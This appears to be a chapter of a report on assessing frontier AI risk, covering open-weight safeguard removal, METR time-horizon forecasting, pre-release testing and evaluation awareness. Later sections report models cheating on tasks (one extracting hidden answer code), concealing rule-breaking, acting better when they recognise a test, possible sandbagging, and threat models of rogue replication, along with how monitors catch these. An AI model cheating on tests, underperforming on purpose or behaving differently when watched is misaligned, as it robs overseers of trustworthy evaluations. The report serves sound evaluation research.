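A company that offers a safe harbour can promise not to sue researchers, but its promise doesn't bind public prosecutors or other companies. The company also needs a way to tell researchers from attackers posing as researchers. Rules of conduct help, for example by forbidding testers to look at other people's data. In the shared system, a jailbreak sent to many companies to be fixed has more chances to leak.

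### Why nobody can recall open weights

Reporting a flaw does the most good when someone can fix it for every user. OpenAI could replace the faulty version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people may keep using the old one.

Publishing a model's weights allows the deepest outside testing, without the developer's cooperation. The Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai makes another argument for openness, which is that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers rather than controlled by a few companies. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, is less sure that openness favours the defence, because an attacker needs only one weakness while defenders have to guard against them all.

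Z.ai said that it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring. Removing the trained refusals takes more effort, but the House Homeland Security Committee put the cost of removing such safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with prompts alone, so someone who removed the safeguards could misuse the model more easily than those tests showed.

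There is also no full list of users to warn, because people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The committee pointed to South Korea, where an attacker broke into several of the largest banks in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committee wants American companies to offer an alternative to Chinese models, and its account doesn't show that the attack would have failed without DeepSeek. CAISI had warned about the weak safeguards of DeepSeek's models a year earlier, but its warning could not take any copies out of use.

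Testing an open-weight model can influence the decision to release it only if the testing happens before the weights are public. Moonshot AI left a short time for such testing with Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment four days before the weights were due to be released, when Moonshot could still have withheld them.

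## Predicting the next model from released ones

Assessors have to predict what a model not yet trained will be able to do by projecting from existing models, usually publicly available ones. A good projection gives the assessor time to write harder tests and the developer time to strengthen safeguards. Forecasters have had some success predicting broad measures of capability a few months ahead, but less success predicting particular dangerous abilities. Trend lines are little help in predicting propensities.

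### Trend lines and METR's time horizon

The simplest method needs only test scores and release dates. The forecaster takes the best score any model had reached by each date, fits a curve through the points and extends it to the next release. Several curves may fit past scores about equally well but give different forecasts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore fits several curves and compares how well each predicts data left out of the fit. On three of four measures, the comparison gave strong evidence that progress had sped up. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

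Percentage scores are awkward to extend because they stop at 100%. METR's time horizon avoids this by measuring the length of task that a model can complete. A model's horizon is the task length, in hours of a human expert's time, at which the model succeeds half the time. It isn't the time the model spends, since AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

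1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. It gives the model a set of software tools, runs it six times on each task and checks the successes for cheating.
4. It fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

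METR then plots the horizons against release dates and calculates how long they take to double. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, 2025) found a doubling time of about seven months over the previous six years. The estimate now depends heavily on the starting year. Using a larger set of 228 tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

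That task set now has too few long tasks to measure the newest models precisely. Only 31 of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve most of the long software tasks at least some of the time. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

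METR published a new version of its time horizon plot in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new version includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

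### A worked projection

Suppose that the best released model has a horizon of 8 hours and that its successor will arrive in a year. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it will then be:

8 × 2^(12/*d*) hours

That is about 26 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 64 hours if it doubles every four.

An assessor usually cares about a particular task, such as an attack that would take a human expert 32 hours. The chance that the model completes it is roughly:

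*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*), where *x* = log₂(horizon / task length)

Today's model has a horizon a quarter as long as the task, so *x* is −2 and the chance of success is 12%. A year later, the chance is 43% on the slower trend and 73% on the faster one.

The formula assumes that each doubling of the horizon adds 1 to *x*. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports fitted curves that are flatter on average, with a slope of roughly 0.6. The last column below uses 0.6 instead of 1. The bottom row uses the fastest of METR's doubling times.

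| Doubling time | Horizon after a year | Success on a 32-hour task, slope 1 | Success on a 32-hour task, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (today's model) | 8 hours | 12% | 23% |
| 7 months | 26 hours | 43% | 46% |
| 4 months | 64 hours | 73% | 65% |
| 89 days | 137 hours | 89% | 78% |

Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that completes the 32-hour attack more than half the time. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the successor falls just short of that threshold. If the horizon doubles every four months, the successor is well past the threshold, and the developer never has a model near 50% to serve as a warning. Models can therefore cross a danger threshold between two releases even when progress is steady.

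Errors in today's horizon affect the forecast less than errors in the doubling time, which compound. METR (2026) estimates that the horizon could be off by about a factor of two in either direction, and by more for the newest models. If the true horizon is 16 hours instead of 8, the trend crosses the threshold one doubling earlier, or four to seven months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that uncertainty in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. It did not test the choice of starting year, which alone changes METR's doubling time by more than half.

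The 50% line also favors the developer, because an attacker can try more than once. At 12% per attempt, ten independent attempts would give a 72% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent. METR found that among tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of about two and a quarter hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would have helped only with the last group.

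An assessor also cannot assume that a horizon measured on one kind of work applies to another. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, so a model with an 8-hour horizon in software might manage only 5 to 12 minutes on those tasks.

### Scaling laws and capability indexes

A trend line uses the date as a stand-in for everything that makes newer models better. Scaling laws instead predict performance from the computing power spent on training. A developer can train a series of small models, measure how the results improve and extend the curve to the size of the model it plans to build.

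Few outsiders can afford to train a series of models at different scales. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 public models instead. Models that did well on one standard benchmark tended to do well on the rest, so a few numbers could summarise each model's ability. Within a family of models, those numbers rose steadily with computing power, though some families used that power more efficiently than others. The paper then fitted S-shaped curves to predict success on harder tasks from the same numbers. Some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models could be predicted from smaller ones.

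Capability indexes also use the idea of a common ability, but they don't require knowing the computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) joined many benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index grew out of this work and uses item response theory, the exam-scoring method that CAISI applied to DeepSeek V4 Pro. The guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index can score a model from whichever benchmarks it has been tested on. A forecaster can therefore compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, even if the older model gets every question wrong on the newer tests. Extending the index to a future date also gives an expected score on each benchmark already on the scale.

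Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's horizons sped up by about 40% later the same year. Because the two measures are built in different ways and sped up within months of each other, the change is less likely to come from a quirk of either one.

Even so, a straight line on such a chart may be partly due to the choice of scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measures of AI capability, unlike temperature scales, don't have units of equal size. Going from a 1-hour to a 2-hour horizon may be a larger or smaller advance than going from 10 hours to 20. This is a bigger problem for claims that AI in general is speeding up than for forecasts of when a model will pass a specific test.

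### How earlier forecasts turned out

METR's original trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months, was too slow to predict Opus 4.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. A year later, doubling every seven months would have given a little over three hours, and doubling every four months would have given eight. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Three hours is below the bottom of its confidence interval, but the measurement is too rough to rule out doubling every four months.

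On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast what the longest horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra allowed for faster recent progress and settled on 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. Less than two months later, after the result for Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still struggle with 24-hour tasks by December, and raised the estimate to more than 100 hours.

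Forecasters have also expected too much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonable arguments that horizons could reach eight hours by August 2025 because developers were greatly increasing the training that rewards models for correct answers. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of just over two hours. Progress in 2025 had been faster than the historical rate, but without the very large jump those arguments suggested.

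A forecast can be accurate for benchmarks but misleading about ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons projected from capability indexes with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, and the people whose completion times it uses as a baseline start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would.

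This matters more for some dangers than for others. Building an attack on a piece of software has a clear goal, and a computer can check whether the attack worked. That makes it closer to METR's tasks than most office work is, so the gap Naam found is a poor reason to discount a forecast of hacking ability.

### Claude Mythos Preview

At least in the comparison with GLM-5.3 described earlier, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) was the first Claude model that Anthropic's researchers credit with building complete cyberattacks on its own. It is a hard test for predictions based on earlier models because the ability was dangerous and specific.

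Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch index. It fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its leading models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Extending that line in March would have underestimated Mythos Preview's score by 5.8 points, or about five months of progress at that rate. It would have underestimated the score of Opus 4.7, a less capable model that followed, by only 1 point, which is within the normal range of error.

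The hacking ability was harder to foresee than the overall score. An index averages over many skills, so even a perfect forecast of it would not have given the date when a model could first link the steps of an attack together. Cotra's forecast covered software engineering. METR's horizon mixes cybersecurity tasks with others, and its task set had become too easy to measure Mythos Preview reliably. The public trends gave good reason to expect models that could handle longer technical tasks in 2026, but they didn't show that one of them would be attacking networks by April.

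A trend based only on cyber tests would have been more useful, especially if the tests gave partial credit. In the 32-step network attack that UK AISI and CAISI used to test Kimi K3, a forecaster can watch the average number of completed steps rise before any model finishes, while the count of completed attacks stays at zero until the first success.

### Why the next model departs from the trend

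Projection assumes that the forces behind past progress will stay equally strong, but in 2026 they did not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. If that is right, each model helps the next arrive sooner, and projections that use a fixed doubling time will keep underestimating progress. Others cannot easily check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

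Pretraining loss gives developers an earlier sign of a model's strength than any public benchmark. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower figure is better. Developers kept their figures secret until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss in these figures fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A line fitted to the data up to 2025 would not have predicted this change.

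Pachocki proposed that developers set limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with the company's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss excellent for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

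Loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards it for good answers. The figures here come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, and o3's was barely lower at 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137, so a minimum allowed loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the stronger o3 through. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

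Kaplan's other objections concern incentives. Developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. A limit on pretraining would also push developers towards small models with very heavy reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, including a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan's employer has a commercial interest in where any limit falls, but the comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5 uses OpenAI's own loss figures.

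Computing power has become a weak guide for a similar reason. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far fewer. Outsiders had generally guessed too high, so a forecaster who relied on their guesses would have underestimated what Anthropic could achieve with a given amount of computing power. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and Ho and colleagues had estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations this year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year. As 机器之心 points out, AI laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models.

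Projections from public trends also start too low, because the strongest models are not public. Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the company's index. An internal model from September 2026 had scored 181.8, and one from November scored 186.3. Anyone projecting from released models would have been trying to predict a model that Anthropic's staff were already using. The November model's lead over Fable 5.2 equals about half a year of progress at Anthropic's older trend of 13.6 points a year.

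Users can also get more out of a model after its release by giving it better tools or combining several agents. Cotra noted that agents had already written a web browser and a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. Either would take one person weeks or months, far beyond the agents' measured horizons. These projects had very precise specifications, and long projects are easier to divide into short pieces than one-hour tasks are. If agents learn to divide projects well, a horizon measured on single tasks will understate what a team of agents can do.

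### Propensities

The case for projecting capabilities is that developers work to increase them and usually succeed. Nobody has shown a similarly steady trend in propensities such as deception or rule-breaking. When Li and colleagues compared new models with their predecessors, rule-breaking rose about as often as it fell. A propensity can also change sharply within a single version, as happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

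Kaplan offered some early evidence of a pattern among models trained together. Anthropic put four models through the same later stages of training and gave each an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, in which a lower score is better. Scores improved from the smallest model, Haiku 5.5 (3.19), through Sonnet 5.5 (3.10) and Opus 5.5 (2.79), to the most capable, Fable 5.2 (2.67). But Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognised the audit. Four models from one company are also too few to establish a trend. Developers can forecast behaviour by starting from real user conversations instead of a trend line.

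### The European rule for similar models

The European code of practice formally allows inference from one model to the next through its rule for "similarly safe or safer" models, described earlier. Applying the rule can replace much of the assessment of a trained model that is nearly ready for release.

If a new model is similar enough to an older one, its developer is excused from outside testing and does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and its report on the model, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The developer must have shown that the older model complies with the code, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The new model must also have comparable benchmark results and similar characteristics, such as its architecture (the basic design of the network). According to the code, developers usually know these details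 only for their own models. In practice, the rule therefore mostly helps companies that are updating their own products.

Inference from released models is most reliable when the new model is a minor revision, or a smaller and cheaper version, of one that has already passed a full assessment. If the new model is no better at anything dangerous, the developer has already considered most of the ways people could misuse it.

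Equal scores are weak evidence, though, when the benchmark is easy for both models. Opus 4.6's results on METR's older task set were consistent with such a wide range of horizons that a successor able to handle tasks several times as long might have had similar results. The code also allows minor increases, which could add up to a large one if a developer compared each model only with the one just before it. Comparing every new version with the last model that outsiders tested would prevent this.

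Similar capabilities don't guarantee similar behaviour. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably have passed a comparison of capability scores. The code's condition on propensities covers only differences the developer knows of, and OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy. In Anthropic's audit, the smallest of the four models had the worst score, so a less capable model may pose less risk of misuse but still behave worse.

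A developer can guard against much of this by testing the new model directly, even briefly, for the propensities and safeguards that matter most. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that a handful of direct tests can greatly limit the worst case.

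## Testing a finished model before its release

Once a model has finished training, assessors can run it instead of forecasting what it can do. Developers do most of this testing themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house and brought in outsiders for the rest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the safety report it published at release on 1 September, describes the work in enough detail to follow each step.

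### The procedure

An assessor starts by listing the threats and setting a threshold for each. Anthropic's list included cyberattacks, automated AI research and models that act against their developer's wishes. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic set two thresholds. A model crosses the lower threshold if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make a known weapon. It crosses the higher threshold if it could replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

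Zhang also wants assessors to describe the attacker before any tests begin, covering technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers write down their analysis plan before a trial for a similar reason. A model that fails to help a student in an afternoon might still help a funded team over a year, so a result means little unless readers know which attacker the testers had in mind.

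The assessor then needs a version of the model with reduced safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Anthropic makes a "helpful-only" version for this purpose, and used an early snapshot of it for the expert tests on weapons and for several automated tests. Even that version occasionally refused or did badly on dangerous biology tasks, though Anthropic thought the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

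The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. People testing Mythos 5.1 on biology generally had web search, research tools and a mode in which the model reasons at length. On ExploitBench, the set of browser-attack tasks, Anthropic gave the model five trials at each of the 41 flaws, with up to 300 turns per trial. It also ran a second version in which the software prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early. Comparing the two versions helps testers tell whether the model lacked the ability or just stopped too soon.

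Different methods don't always give consistent results. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. But biologists who worked with it gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the higher threshold, partly because it produced few new ideas and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic couldn't say with confidence whether the model crossed the lower threshold, so it assumed that the model did and applied the matching safeguards.

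The assessor tests those safeguards separately, then repeats the most important tests on the final version of the model. Anthropic based its overall judgement on the version it intended to release and the trend across earlier snapshots.

Finally, the assessor reports what nobody tested. In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said that it had not checked the model against Anthropic's own thresholds or assessed its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Without that statement, readers might assume that METR had approved the model in general.

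Inconclusive results belong in the report as well. On a test of covert influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range of Anthropic's second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and its targets were simulated people.

### Why capability and safeguards need separate tests

Anthropic releases the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1, for the general public, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted organisations. Anthropic did the same with the next version in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

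Testing only Mythos 5.1 or only Fable 5.1 would have misled an assessor. Mythos 5.1 had the strongest hacking ability of any model Anthropic had released. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, but when its filters flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. The filters came on consistently in Anthropic's hacking tests, so Fable 5.1 did about as well as Opus 4.8. An assessor who tested only Fable 5.1 would have concluded that the new model was no better at hacking than the old one. That is true for ordinary customers while the filters work, but not for someone who finds a way past the filters or steals the weights and runs them without any. An assessor who tested only Mythos 5.1 would have overstated what the public could do with Fable 5.1.

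Safeguards also come in layers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the extra protections it has in normal use. In those tests, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Yet Anthropic judged Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards to be about as robust as Fable 5.1's. Evaluators who report a result about safeguards therefore need to specify which layers were on.

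Testing safeguards also requires counting the harmless requests they block, because a filter that blocked everything would pass any test of robustness. Anthropic chose a wide margin of safety for Fable 5.1 and accepted that its filters would stop some legitimate work. They blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's filters did at launch, but more than Opus 5's.

Testing a version with reduced safeguards is useful for measuring a model's capability but can give a badly misleading estimate of its propensity. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the helpful-only GPT-5 acted deceptively 28.36% of the time, averaged over 24 test environments. The ordinary GPT-5 did so 2.46% of the time, about half the rate of o3. Using the helpful-only figure to describe the ordinary GPT-5 would overstate its deceptiveness more than elevenfold.

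### METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025 METR spent two weeks assessing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release. It considered two dangers that could lead to AI systems taking control from people. One was that AI might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other was "rogue replication", in which an AI system gathers the resources it needs to run without human help and avoids being shut down. Both could occur before a model's release, so METR also tried to estimate an upper limit on how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months.

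The main test used 170 of the tasks from which METR calculates time horizons. METR let the model process up to 32 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, the most it had allowed up to then. The model's time horizon at a 50% success rate was 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes), compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. At an 80% success rate, the model's horizon was about half an hour.

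METR also set two projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each. One was a program to tell users when and where to look at the stars, and the other was a text-based adventure game. The model and an earlier checkpoint together attempted each project five times and failed every time, as GPT-5 had.

METR projected future horizons by extending the growth rate of horizons in OpenAI's past models from the new result. It allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had had an equally strong model in-house 60 days earlier, and took a figure near the top of the range of projections. This gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and that a model at that level would still be too unreliable to pose either danger. Agents had also tended to do worse in messy real work than on METR's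 tasks.

Test scores alone could not support this conclusion, so METR asked OpenAI for a set of assurances:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend that OpenAI expected from its growing use of computing power. OpenAI had no particular reason to think the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.
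- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any tool or technique known to improve performance drastically.
- OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work or evaluations, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

OpenAI also shared confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit. METR did not verify any of the assurances and assumed they were true.

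METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5 and that further development would pose little risk from the two dangers for six months. The conclusion held only if progress stayed on trend, without a breakthrough in algorithms or an especially large increase in computing power. METR did not assess the model's alignment or its potential for misuse, including help with weapons. Nor did it assess general sabotage of OpenAI's work, and it thought that doing so would require much closer cooperation with the company. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, but METR reported that the company's review had not changed any conclusions.

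Later models came close to the worst case in METR's forecast. By METR's standard method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of about 11 hours in June 2026, although METR did not consider that measurement robust. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February. The forecast covered only OpenAI's models, but if it had been applied to the whole industry, Opus 4.6 would have nearly reached the worst case.

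### When the test makes a model look weaker

The software that runs a model as an agent can change its score by more than a new model does. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with both OpenAI's own Codex software and METR's usual set-up. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes in the main test but under an hour with Codex. An assessor who used only Codex would have judged the model much weaker than GPT-5. The two sets of tasks were not identical, but METR expected them to be reasonably comparable. It suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different way of working.

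Faulty tasks also lower the measured horizon. METR read through many failed attempts and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or needed something the agent didn't have. Leaving them out raised the model's horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR noted that this check was biased because it looked for faults only in tasks the model had failed. The same correction raised GPT-5's horizon by the same proportion, about 28%, so the ratio between the two models didn't change, even though both figures had been too low.

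A score can also be too low because the model stops working too early. On CoBench, Anthropic's test of how well models find the causes of past engineering problems, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff had the impression that Mythos 5.1 was more useful for such work. One possible explanation is that Mythos 5.1 tended to make shorter investigations within the same budget.

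The opposite problem is that a model may cheat, and scorers then have to decide how to score successes achieved by cheating. METR found 14 cases of cheating in 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and counted them as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the estimated time horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes, which would not have changed the conclusion.

By June 2026 the same decision determined the result. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

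| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

A model that cheated may or may not have been able to do the task honestly, so none of these is clearly the right answer, and METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. The independent test was too uncertain to support that conclusion without OpenAI's data, so METR relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

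Assessors are also running short of tasks that are hard enough. Earlier that month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities quickly, but could not find one. The results were consistent with normal progress, and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic suggested the same, but METR would have needed more hard tasks to establish a limit by testing alone.

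### Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance

Better elicitation helps when a model is trying to do the task. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, making its propensities look safer than they are. Or it may do worse on purpose, hiding a capability.

Researchers measure a model's awareness of being tested in several ways, which give very different rates. The simplest is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and count how often it mentions being in a test. Anthropic found such remarks in 0.8% of cases for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works, and found signs of awareness that the model had not put into words in 6.5% of cases. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art*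 (2026) cites both figures. It also cites a newer Anthropic technique for translating activations into text, which detected unspoken signs of awareness 16% of the time.

Anthropic used a stricter definition for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. An AI investigator examined the model's internal states during an automated audit of its behaviour, and a judge looked for cases in which awareness of the test had shaped a choice. The judge found such cases in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not report whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers know that the audit is less reliable than it looks, but without this information they can't correct its results.

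To measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with o3 by editing its chain of thought. When they removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate of covert actions (breaking rules and hiding it) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second comparison, they inserted such reasoning and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An assessor who relied on the 13.2% figure would have seen little more than half the rate of covert actions that appeared without the test-related reasoning. Editing a model's reasoning is artificial and may have other effects, but the rate moved in the expected direction both times.

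A correlation between a model's awareness of tests and its good behavior is weaker evidence that the awareness causes the behavior. Apollo Research noticed such a correlation between GPT-5's awareness of tests and its honesty, but later stopped regarding it as clear evidence of a causal link.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to measure, because a successful case looks just like inability. METR searched for it in 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that included the model's reasoning. It read 30 of them by hand and used an AI monitor to screen the other 51. The monitor flagged seven, all of them false alarms. In an earlier METR test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. Developers rarely report this kind of positive control.

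Let *p* be the share of transcripts in which the model openly reasons about underperforming. If the monitor catches each case with probability 0.79, the chance of finding nothing in 51 independent transcripts is (1 − 0.79*p*)⁵¹. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 7%. The search therefore made frequent, open sandbagging unlikely, but did not rule out lower rates. It also provided no direct evidence about sandbagging that the model never mentioned in its reasoning. METR acknowledged that its evidence was weak, and gave more weight to how closely the model's scores matched the trend and OpenAI's expectations.

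METR (2026) had a similar worry about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. In March, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low. But it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the assessment, which had also missed some minor cases of misaligned behaviour. It recommended investigating evaluation awareness and hidden reasoning more deeply.

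Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that outside assessors can no longer make rigorous claims about such behaviour if they see only what a model writes. It said that a model capable of deception may act harmlessly whenever it suspects a test, so more tests of the same kind would not expose it. It added that reading the chain of thought helps only when the model writes its suspicion down, and that training may teach models to leave it out. Apollo concluded that assessors should be able to examine the model's activations, which are harder to disguise, as well as the full chain of thought, and to fine-tune the model or use versions with fewer safeguards.

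It also asked for access to steering, in which researchers adjust the activations directly. Anthropic had used steering to suppress signs of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found that some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. Apollo Research thinks a developer that relies on such a method internally should give its outside assessors an equivalent, unless it can show that they don't need one.

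The experiments with o3 and the Claude models are good evidence that this access can reveal things ordinary tests miss, but they don't show that it would reveal everything. The rates of 0.8%, 6.5% and 16% depend heavily on the method, and nobody has a reliable measure of a model's true awareness to check them against. Access to a model's internals also gives developers more secrets to protect. Apollo Research suggests isolated facilities for the most sensitive work, but leaves the technical details to later research. It has an interest in the matter because it carries out these evaluations for developers.

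In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But if a later model misbehaved much less, it might be better aligned, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to tell which from a traditional pre-release evaluation without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

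### When the tested version is not the released one

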